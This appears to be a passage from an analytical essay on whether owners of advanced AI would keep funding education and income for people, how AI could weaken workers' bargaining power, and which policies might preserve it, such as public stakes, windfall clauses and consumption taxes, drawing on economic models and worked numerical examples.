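In the nineteenth century, governments built primary schools partly because they feared rebellion, and owners of AI could fear it too. But a school takes years to change how people behave, while a monthly payment helps at once, so owners who want people to be content may choose the payment.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has committed an initial $250 million to help people through the economic changes that AI may bring. Its programme gives an idea of what such money might buy. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba list support for job seekers, insurance against lost wages, and ways to give everyone a lasting share of economic growth. They note that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed and expect it to be only part of the answer. They don't present the programme as a way to prevent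 unrest, and they want to judge it partly by whether people gain broader capabilities, but most of the measures they describe provide security and income rather than education.

AI owners might also fund schooling because they fear unrest. But rulers with this motive have usually wanted people to have only a limited education, and the motive would weaken if AI made rebellion easier to prevent.

Governments may have a stronger reason than private owners to fund people if they fear a foreign rival. Nineteenth-century armies needed soldiers who could read. In Catalini and colleagues' model of an AI arms race, a country's security depends only on how its AI compares with its rival's:

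security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

The number ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Catalini and colleagues use the model to argue that rival countries will neglect safety because safety work slows them down. The model also suggests they would neglect schools. If a billion dollars adds more to security when spent on computing power than on education, a frightened government will spend it on computing power.

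That model leaves out the danger of depending on machines. If an enemy disabled a country's data centres or corrupted its AI, the country would need people who could run its hospitals, power stations and water supply without AI. A careful government might therefore train a large reserve of such people, but defence gives it no similar reason to teach people to question the government.

### Finding rare talent

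Even very capable AI might leave some work for exceptional people. Finding one brilliant scientist could then justify schooling every child, as finding good managers did in Galor and Moav's argument.

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make the search for talent much cheaper. People could try many kinds of work in simulations and quickly find out what they are good at, even if they could never have afforded to try them before. This would help talented people from poor families, but it would weaken the case for schooling everyone.

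Suppose owners want to find one child in 10,000. Governments in rich countries spend an average of $12,438 a year on each student below university level, so twelve years of school for all 10,000 children would cost about $1.5 billion. Giving each child a $100 test would cost $1 million, and the owners could then pay for a long education for the one they chose.

A child who has never learned fractions is unlikely to reveal a gift for algebra, so the search for talent might have to include several years of teaching. If AI tutors made that teaching very cheap, owners could offer it to every child and still gain more than they spent. But they would stop paying for most children once they had found the few they wanted.

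### What AI companies fund now

AI companies already spend money on education, and Microsoft has made one of the largest pledges. In 2025 it promised schools, colleges and nonprofits around the world more than $4 billion over five years, partly in cash and partly in AI and cloud technology. That is about $800 million a year, or less than two days of the $170 billion in capital spending that Microsoft expects in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count.

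Also in 2025, Google promised American education $1 billion over three years for AI literacy programmes, research funding and cloud computing. That is about a sixth of one per cent of its expected capital spending in 2026. The total also includes the value of paid AI tools that Google gives to students for free (Cai, *Google commits US$1bn for AI training at US universities*). Giving a subscription to a student who would never have bought one costs Google less than the list price. Google's chief executive told a White House meeting that $150 million of the billion would go to grants for AI education and digital wellbeing, including $3 million for the nonprofit code.org to update its curriculum (Pichai, 2025, *CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce*).

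The two pledges total about $1.13 billion a year. If all of it were cash for ordinary schools, it would pay for about 91,000 students at the average cost in rich countries. American public schools have roughly 50 million students. At the same cost per student, the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are investing this year would pay for nearly 60 million students.

Most of the companies' education money helps people use AI, often the donor's own. Microsoft wants 20 million people to earn a credential in AI skills within two years, and it has put its donations and sales to schools in the same part of the company. Google offers free AI training and career certificates to every American college student. OpenAI gives teachers in 55 school systems a free version of ChatGPT (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems*). In Britain, OpenAI gave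 £1 million to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to teach AI skills for work to up to 25,000 young people, which is £40 each if it reaches all of them.

Teachers receive similar training through the National Academy for AI Instruction, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI fund together with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. Education Week reported in March 2026 that the academy had $23 million to train 400,000 teachers over five years, or about $58 per teacher. OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in computing access, engineering support and other non-cash help. Teachers rather than company salespeople do most of the training, but the subject is still how to use AI in the classroom.

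The motive for this training resembles Galor and Moav's on a small scale. A teacher who knows how to use ChatGPT makes ChatGPT more valuable, so OpenAI gains from the teacher's skill. If part of the skill works only with one company's product, a rival can't benefit from all of it, which reduces the free-rider problem. But a short course is enough, and people will need even less training as AI becomes easier to use. This motive also gives companies little reason to fund general education, because they can sell a chatbot to a school even if its pupils are bad at algebra.

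Companies may also give to improve their reputation. Microsoft announced its $4 billion pledge a week after laying off workers, and The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* connected the two events in its headline. In October 2026 the company offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees, about 27% of its workforce, according to Scripps News' *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the pledge was meant to distract from the layoffs, since Microsoft had run a large philanthropy programme for years. But public anger gives a company more reason to be generous, and that reason weakens once public opinion can no longer hurt it. A large pledge also gets more attention than twelve years of ordinary schooling.

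### Generosity

Some owners may fund people simply because they want them to live well. AI can't make this motive obsolete, and rich owners could act on it at little cost.

The OpenAI Foundation has the money to fund human capability on a large scale. In late 2025 it held a stake in OpenAI worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Its giving is growing quickly from a very low level. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and announced $40.5 million of grants in 2025. In March 2026 its chair promised at least $1 billion over the following year. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) says the money is for curing diseases, helping people through economic change, making AI safer and supporting communities, and lists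 no programme for general schooling.

Some of this money does support wider human capability. Part of it goes to health, where a new treatment can help millions of people. The foundation also gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026 for community services, the arts and local journalism. These groups can use any company's AI or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Good local journalism can help people follow public affairs and judge for themselves, whether or not an employer values that ability.

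Schools are harder for a donor to fund because the cost recurs every year. If the foundation spent 5% of its $130 billion stake annually, it could pay for about 520,000 students at the average cost in rich countries. But AI could make its owners so much richer, and teaching so much cheaper, that a few generous owners would be enough to fund broad schooling. If the stake became a hundred times as valuable and schooling cost the same, 5% would pay for 52 million students, slightly more than all the pupils in American public schools.

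The pupils' education would still depend on what those owners cared about. A donor might prefer medical research to schools, lose interest, or leave the fortune to less generous heirs. Donors also choose what to teach, and most would be reluctant to fund lessons that turn pupils against them.

### How the motives compare

These motives could combine. Owners who want customers and fear unrest might pay for a basic income, others looking for talent might offer every child an AI tutor, and generous ones might fund medicine. People could then be healthy and comfortable but still learn little about how to judge what companies and governments tell them. Apart from generosity, the need to check AI is the only one of these motives that would lead owners to fund much independent judgement, and that funding would probably reach few people unless the law required a lot of checking.

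| Motive | Would it survive AI that does skilled work? | How many people would it cover? | What would it pay for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking AI | For a while, and longer where firms must pay for mistakes | Probably thousands per profession, but millions under strict laws | Long training and independent judgement |
| Human service and craft | Yes, if buyers still prefer people | As many as buyers want to employ | Performance, craft and personal attention |
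| Customers | While owners sell to the public | Most people | Income |
| Selling AI products | Until people need no training to use them | Millions | Short courses in using AI |
| Social peace | While owners fear unrest | Anyone who might rebel | Income and basic, obedient schooling |
| National rivalry and defence | Partly | Specialists and perhaps a large reserve | Technical skills and loyalty |
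| Finding rare talent | While exceptional people can still improve on AI | Everyone in the search, then very few | Tests and cheap lessons, then a long education for those chosen |
| Reputation | While public opinion can hurt owners | Groups the public notices | Visible gifts, often of the donor's products |
| Generosity | Yes, but it depends on the donor | Anywhere from a few people to everyone | Whatever the donor values, at present mainly health and adapting to AI |

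## What happens to people's bargaining power if their skills are not needed?

An owner who funds schools out of generosity, or to improve a company's reputation, can stop at any time. That would matter less if people could force owners to keep paying. The last step in the argument about AI is that people couldn't, because they would lose their bargaining power once nobody needed their work.

### How being needed gives people leverage

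Workers' power over an employer comes mainly from being able to leave. They can strike or quit, and an employer who can't replace them has to offer more. They can also refuse to work in industries they consider harmful, so those industries may have to pay extra to attract staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) points out that such industries could use AI instead.

Governments need people too. Most raise much of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, so they benefit when people prosper, and they can collect taxes cheaply because most people pay without resisting. Officials decide how strictly to apply the law, and soldiers can refuse orders. A ruler who mistreats the population risks angering soldiers' families, and people can revolt as a last resort. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an army of drones could obey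 unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to.

Nearly everyone has some leverage because their skills are needed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that this leverage is widely spread because nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a few people can own most of the capital and even more of the AI. Rulers of oil states depend little on their people's taxes or skills, but they still need soldiers and officials. AI could weaken people's leverage as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials at the same time.

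### What a general strike would cost the owners

In the extended model, owners have savings of 2, which they can spend on machines or AI. Each unit spent on AI supplies *a* units of skilled labour. Suppose every worker goes on strike and owners can't at first change what they have bought. Without AI, the machines stand idle and owners lose all their income.

With AI at a = 2, owners have 0.83 in machines and 1.17 in AI, and the AI does more than twice as much work as all the workers combined. If the workers leave, output falls from 2.10 to 1.66. But owners no longer pay 0.42 in wages, so their income falls by only 0.02, or about 1.5%. If they then move 0.17 from machines into AI, they recover that loss.

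| | Owners' income before the strike | During the strike | After owners rearrange their capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, with schools | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| AI at a = 0.31, no schools | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AI at a = 0.5, no schools | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| AI at a = 2, no schools | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.68 |

Owners won't pay more to avoid a strike than the strike would cost them. At a = 2, a school tax of 35% would cost them 0.59, about 24 times as much as a strike. Striking would also cost the strikers all their pay. Workers also become less important to the government. If it taxed all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that came from workers would fall from two thirds without AI to one fifth at a = 2.

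At lower values of *a*, workers have more leverage, but only until owners can buy more AI. In a real economy that could take years, because it requires building data centres, and a strike can succeed in weeks. Some people might also keep jobs that AI can't do. If the technicians who repair power lines walked out, they could stop the data centres as well as the factories. Everyone else would benefit from that leverage only if the technicians were willing to strike for them.

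The example leaves out every kind of power that doesn't come from doing useful work. Strikers can vote for a different government or go to court. Some might sabotage machines. A police officer whose brother is on strike may be slow to clear the factory gate. Whether votes and laws can protect people whose work nobody needs depends partly on why those people got them and have kept them.

### Why elites gave poor people the vote

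Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, even though a poor majority could use it to tax the rich. The elites could have offered money instead, but once the unrest had passed, they would have had both the wish and the power to stop paying. Economists call this a commitment problem. Extending the vote solved it by letting the poor set taxes themselves, even when there was no threat of revolution.

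Some invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose nine families in ten earn 50 a year and the tenth earns 550. A revolution would destroy 46% of the country's wealth and leave each poor family with 60 a year. The highest tax that people wouldn't evade is 30%, and sharing the proceeds equally would raise a poor family's income to 65. If the elite pays this tax only when a revolt is possible, one year in five, a poor family averages 53 a year and would do better to revolt. If the poor have the vote, each poor family gets 65 every year, which is more than it would get from a revolution. Each rich family's income falls to 415, but a revolution would have left it with nothing.

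Surprisingly, the model also implies that frequent threats of revolt can help the elite keep control of the government. If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, payments in those years would bring their average income to 63.5, and the elite would not have to give up control. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a full democracy in 1919. In their account, German workers threatened revolt so often that they could expect the payments to continue.

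British history fits the theory fairly well. After riots across the countryside in 1830, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that his reform aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Hyde Park riots of 1866 came a year before a reform that increased the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Elsewhere, the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany led to democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

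Voting rights may also have expanded because elites came to believe in wider suffrage, parties wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform to strengthen its own position. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women. Women's suffrage is an encouraging exception because it suggests that people can win political rights without being about to overthrow the government.

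But the model doesn't show whether people would keep those rights after they lost the power to revolt, because it assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people become harder to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. AI could make excluding them easier.

### Paying people or repressing them

A newer model lets owners overthrow democracy. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, assume that workers are more likely to revolt when owners receive a larger share of income, because workers then have less to lose and more to seize. In a one-period version, the chance that the regime survives is

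chance of survival = labour's share of income / (β × owners' share)

Here β measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be. If β is 3 and workers receive 60% of income, the regime has a 50% chance of surviving. If they receive half, the chance falls to 33%. So automation at first makes workers a greater threat to the regime, even though their work is less useful. Each firm ignores this risk when it automates, because its own machines hardly change it.

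A government that acts for the owners can reduce the danger of revolt by slowing automation, sharing income with workers, or repressing them. Sharing costs more as automation spreads, because it takes larger payments to keep workers from revolting. Repression costs a fixed share of output, since the government needs about the same security forces however little workers earn. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak. They find the same when firms can create new kinds of work for people.

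Owners in a democracy make a similar comparison. When capital is very abundant, they prefer a coup if the tax rate is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

In this model, if repression costs 20% of output and fails 5% of the time, owners prefer a coup when taxes exceed 24%. If AI surveillance reduced the cost to 5% of output, they would prefer a coup when taxes exceed about 10%.

These numbers show an incentive and don't predict a coup. The model assumes that owners can coordinate perfectly and that none of them values democracy for its own sake, and it doesn't include a general who refuses to take part. Past governments have responded to similar unrest in different ways. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state used repression, but American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. A country's existing laws and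 habits probably have a large influence on how its government responds, and the model largely leaves them out.

### Institutions that can work without people

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if no one deliberately seizes power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people's work and judgement. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

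Companies grow and sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI earned most of the income, companies would have more reason to produce what AI systems and their owners need, such as computing power. States would also depend less on people as AI took over the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear as their communities failed. AI systems can now write and recommend ideas, and increasingly exchange them with one another, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who believed it.

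Losing influence in one of these areas can weaken people in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. If this leads to weaker regulation and more public support, the company can replace more workers and use the added profit the same way.

Attempts to protect people can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people are safer from poverty, but they depend on the state for their living and it no longer needs their taxes. If the state also controls what AI systems may tell people, to protect them from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe.

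People could lose their bargaining power even if nobody wants that to happen. A manager replaces staff with AI because a competitor has done so, and a minister relies on AI advice because it is quicker and often better. Those who refuse may lose customers or fall behind a rival country. People could become richer and safer for a time. They would still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain the laws. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford to live.

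How much influence people would lose depends on how large a further loss each loss causes. Suppose losing 10% of their influence over the economy causes people to lose 5% of their influence over the state, which causes them to lose another 2.5% of their economic influence, and so on. The losses would level off at a total of about 20%. If every loss caused another just as large, people would eventually have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the strength of these effects. They make a good case that people could gradually lose influence, but a much weaker one that the loss would be permanent.

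### Cutting education before the machines are ready

Part of this process could begin long before AI can replace most workers. Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to develop the skills it requires, so they invest in AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

In the earlier example, a year of secondary school costs the state $5,000 and raises the pupil's pay enough to return $300 a year in taxes. If officials expect AI to wipe out the gain in pay after 15 years, they expect to get back only $4,500 instead of $12,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop paying for that year of school, and the pupil would lose it before the AI even exists.

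The officials could be wrong. If AI took ten years longer than they expected, the schooling would have returned $7,500, but it would be too late to teach the pupil at 15. Firms that couldn't find skilled workers would also have more reason to buy AI, so the forecast would help bring about what it predicted. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but give no data showing that it has started.

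Cutting schooling also weakens people's ability to win it back. Suppose workers have won the 35% school tax in the extended model and *a* is 0.5. The economy then has so much skilled labour that owners buy no AI, and a general strike at first takes their whole income. Even after they have moved capital into AI, the strike costs them 10% of their income. If the government abolishes the tax, owners buy AI instead, and a strike costs them 21% at first and nothing later.

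The damage can spread beyond job skills. People who never learned to follow a budget or run a meeting will find it harder to notice when the government cuts school funding and to organise against it, which makes the next cut easier. Parents and teachers can interrupt this process if they can still vote, so much depends on how well voting protects people whose work is no longer needed.

### Power that doesn't come from work

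Critics of the argument can point out that people don't need economically useful skills to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on how to hold AI agents responsible for harm, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. On this view, a population that wants schools can tax AI companies to pay for them.

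Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote. But pensioners also have allies whom the economy needs. Workers pay for pensions, expect to draw one later, and often have parents who live on one. If nobody's work were necessary, the economy would not need these allies either. Pensioners' success is good evidence that a group can keep its power without working, but no whole population has ever had to do so.

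Owning property doesn't depend on being productive either. Someone with enough shares in AI companies could pay for a child's education without earning a wage. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. That is a warning about political influence, but a family that has lost influence can still pay for lessons if it keeps its income. The more serious problem is that most people own too little to live on.

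Voters may not use their power to support public spending on people. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why people whose jobs are exposed to automation tend to support right-wing populist parties, which often don't favour expanding welfare payments. If displaced workers want status or secure work more than money from the state, a majority of them might not vote for better schools or a basic income.

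Some economists think technology gets too much of the blame for workers' loss of bargaining power. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that deliberate policy decisions weakened American workers and held back their wages. If they are right, better policy could strengthen workers again. But on their account, workers lost power even though they could vote and employers still needed them. It is hard to see why voting would protect workers better once employers no longer needed them.

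Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, explain how votes could lose influence even if elections continue. Inequality gives rich people more influence over politicians and encourages corruption, populism and public anger. This weakens democracy and makes it harder to tax the rich, so inequality grows further. They think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed this up, but that governments can still prevent it. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that the enormous cost of computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators. Public opinion is still unsettled, so voters could demand something different.

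Some leaders of AI companies share these worries. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that democracy rests on the idea that the economy needs the whole population. Without that economic leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working", and he fears that this has already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 he repeated a senior Republican's concern that capital would end up with far too much leverage.

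These statements make it harder to argue that owners won't notice their new advantage, though they aren't independent evidence, and a warning about AI's power can also advertise it. Amodei also tells billionaires that supporting a good tax on extreme wealth is in their interest, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This is close to Earl Grey's argument for reform, and it works only while billionaires have a reason to fear the mob.

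### Displaced graduates and unrest

AI might also help ordinary people defend themselves better. A tenant could use it to challenge an eviction, and a few volunteers could organise a campaign that once needed paid staff. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster institutions. Amodei proposes that anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Without such a rule, the side with more computing power would probably have better legal help. The government could also use AI to find the organisers of a protest before it began.

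Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, expects AI to make unrest more likely in the near future. He begins with the example of horses, whose numbers in America fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Horses were strong but had no social power, so they couldn't resist. People can resist, but Turchin argues that poverty and anger alone don't produce revolutions. Discontented people need leaders who can organise them, and these leaders often come from educated groups that expected a place in the elite and didn't get one.

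Among the people whose careers AI threatens, Turchin worries most about lawyers, because a law degree is a common route into politics and many revolutionary leaders, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, had trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates who report a salary earn around $190,000, but about half earn around $60,000, and many have student debts of $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. If automation left many young lawyers without careers, he would expect a decade of serious instability.

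A list of famous revolutionaries is weak evidence about lawyers, because lawyers are common in every kind of politics. Turchin also agrees with a reader who objected that the number of people at the ages most prone to revolt is now falling, though he thinks other causes of instability matter more. Unemployment among new graduates in the United States was not unusually high in the summer of 2026.

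Even so, his theory describes a form of leverage that could grow as people's skills lose their value in the job market. For some years, unemployed graduates would still have the knowledge and connections to organise, and governments might not yet have the technology to stop them. They could use that time to win lasting rights for everyone. But a ruler who saw educated people without careers as the main threat would have a reason to educate fewer of them.

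## What could keep broad capability funded?

People can try to win lasting rights before unrest begins. Economists, unions and AI researchers have proposed taxes, public funds, school laws and new kinds of AI that might ensure people continue to receive money. But a measure that works today may fail later, so it matters who would enforce it once owners no longer need workers.

### Why promises may not last

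Suppose the owners in the extended model promise, while they still depend on workers, to pay the 35% school tax forever. Once AI reaches *a* = 2, a strike would cost them far less than the tax, so they would gain by breaking the promise. Workers who foresee this will give up little in exchange for the promise, even if the owners are sincere when they make it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites solved this commitment problem by giving poor people the vote.

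Votes protect a promise of funding less reliably if owners can afford to overturn elections. The promise is safer when someone other than the owners already holds the money, or when owners would lose something they still value by breaking it. For example, a family that owns shares doesn't have to ask for them again each year, and an owner who relies on the courts to protect a patent has some reason to want governments to keep obeying courts.

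Building such protections takes time, and governments tend to act late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes all followed major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. Delay probably harmed workers less then, because industry still needed them when the reforms came. If AI makes workers less necessary and governments wait for mass unemployment before acting, workers will by then have little leverage from withholding their labor.

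Acting early could also be a mistake. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) thinks fears for the tax base are probably overstated and warns against changing it on the assumption that labour income will fall. That is a good reason to start with measures that would do little harm if AI turns out to need people.

### Building AI that needs skilled people

Nobody would have to force owners to fund schools if AI kept making skilled people profitable. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls for governments to steer the technology in that direction. The paper distinguishes five kinds of technological change and calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable.

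| Kind of change | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
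| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises | Rises |

Better tools don't always raise pay, because they can also lower prices. If an electrician installs twice as much cable in a day but the price per metre falls by 60%, the day's work brings in 20% less. Tools that narrow the gap between beginners and experts help beginners but expose experts to more competition. New tasks avoid both problems because they require expertise that few people have yet.

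New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had job specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, and did little for the less educated workers whom automation had displaced.

The paper suggests several reasons why firms aren't already building AI to create new tasks, even if those tasks would be very useful. One is that a firm can profit from automation even when it makes production less efficient. Suppose a firm produces 100 and pays its workers 50 because it depends on their special knowledge, though they could earn only 30 elsewhere. A machine that makes them replaceable cuts output to 90. If the firm then pays them 30, the owners' income rises from 50 to 60. Another reason is that AI developers have built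 their businesses around selling automation, and many see AI that surpasses people at everything as the highest goal of their field.

The paper proposes nine remedies. The most practical starts with health care and education. American governments fund 43% of health spending and 92% of school spending, so they could buy AI that helps nurses and teachers do more difficult work. Governments would also hire AI experts, direct research grants towards pro-worker tools, and run competitions for the best ones. Companies would no longer pay more tax for hiring a person than for buying software that replaces one. The other remedies are stronger competition law, more say for workers, protection against firms using employees' expertise to train their replacements, and looser licensing rules, so that a nurse with good AI could do some of a doctor's work.

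All this depends on people learning new tasks well before AI does. If people need three years to learn a task and AI needs ten, the skill stays scarce for seven years after a worker is trained. If AI needs only four, the skill stays scarce for one year, and neither the worker nor an owner has much reason to pay for the training. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that let anyone do anything without expertise would destroy the scarcity value of labour. They think such a tool is distant and that AI isn't ready to automate most expert work, but AI has become considerably more capable since they wrote that in February 2026. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, note that steering technology towards helping workers stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

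### Spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine also want AI that works with people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they admit that this can't last forever, but they hope it will last long enough for many people to acquire wealth, data and AI systems of their own. They call their plan "avert, diffuse, democratize".

The first part is to build defences against engineered pandemics, hacking and AI that escapes control. Drago and Laine fear that a disaster would persuade governments to put all powerful AI under a few people's control. They would rather reduce the danger, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that it remains safe for many people to have AI.

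The second part spreads AI through cheap open models and tools that small firms can train on their local knowledge. Later, each person would have an AI agent that follows their wishes and earns money for them. The law would forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The third part strengthens democracy through campaign finance reform, anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. AI could help by tracking which companies lobbied for a bill.

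The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the second part. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he argues that companies already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, so extra effort would add little and might speed up AI development. He would require AI companies to let outsiders adapt their models and give everyone an AI representative that looks after their interests, so that people could negotiate while they still have power. Laine replied that the direction of AI depends heavily on what its developers believe, so people can still change it.

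One commenter asked how such representatives would stay loyal when everyone in power would want to dismantle the system, and what they could bargain with on behalf of a worker whom robots outperform. Another answered that the powerful are divided and some would defend the system against others. Such divisions may keep the representatives loyal for a time, but they don't give the worker anything to bargain with, whereas a share of the AI economy would.

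### Owning a share of AI

In the extended model at *a* = 2, workers earn 0.42, compared with 0.97 when owners paid for schools. If workers also held a third of the machines and AI, their total income would return to about 0.97. They would find it hard to buy a share that large on such low wages, so they would need to acquire it earlier.

A government could acquire shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that would give the public part-ownership of these companies. If each company handed over new shares equal to 2% of its existing ones every year, a public fund that kept them all would own about a third of the company after twenty years. Korinek and Lockwood also favour public stakes, partly as insurance. The shares would pay modestly if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy,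 so this measure is useful even if Long is right. They add that public stakes can capture AI's returns without distorting investment. That is true if the government buys the shares at a fair price, but requiring companies to hand them over takes future profits from existing owners and could discourage investment.

In Alaska, the money in such a fund has proved more secure than the payments from it. The state has saved part of its oil royalties since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution protects the money in the fund, but only an ordinary law set the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. Residents still have the fund and their votes, but the dividend is no longer guaranteed and now depends on the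 yearly budget process, as school funding does.

Shares in people's own names are harder to take back, because seizing them would undermine the property rights that protect rich owners too. An American law of 2025 does this on a small scale, giving $1,000, invested in shares, to children born between 2025 and 2028. If the money grew by 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18, roughly a quarter of the cost of one year of school in a rich country. People can also sell what they own. In the 1990s many Russians sold the vouchers that entitled them to a share of state companies, often very cheaply.

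AI companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. Because these promises are voluntary, a company could break them later unless it has signed a contract that outsiders can enforce.

### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments could instead leave ownership alone and tax the income it produces. They now rely heavily on taxing wages. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries tax labour income much more heavily than capital income. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. With 60 in wages and 40 in capital income, it collects 24. If AI then raises total income by a fifth, to 120, but wages fall to 40, the country still collects 24.

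Raising the tax on wages wouldn't help for long. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can collect from it, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If labour's share is two thirds and ε is 0.5, the limit is 50% of output. If labour's share falls to 20%, the limit is 18%, and reaching it takes a tax rate of 91%. The United States now collects about 25% of its output in taxes of all kinds. Output might grow so much that 18% of it would exceed today's tax revenue, but people would probably still compare their incomes with the owners'.

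Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. A steady 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. It doesn't reduce the reward for saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Replacing every other American tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax profits that come from owning something scarce, such as land, radio frequencies or a monopoly, since taxing these profits doesn't discourage useful investment.

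A tax on an AI service that people buy for themselves fits this approach, but a tax on computing power makes it more expensive to build anything with AI. By contrast, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that, in its model, taxing AI itself becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. The paper suggests this could happen soon.

Korinek and Lockwood's model covers a single economy, so owners can't escape a tax by moving abroad, but a real company can build its data centre wherever taxes are lowest. Taxes on consumption and land are harder to avoid this way, because consumption is taxed where the customer lives and land can't be moved. Taxing profits takes cooperation between countries. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to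 exempt American companies from its main rules.

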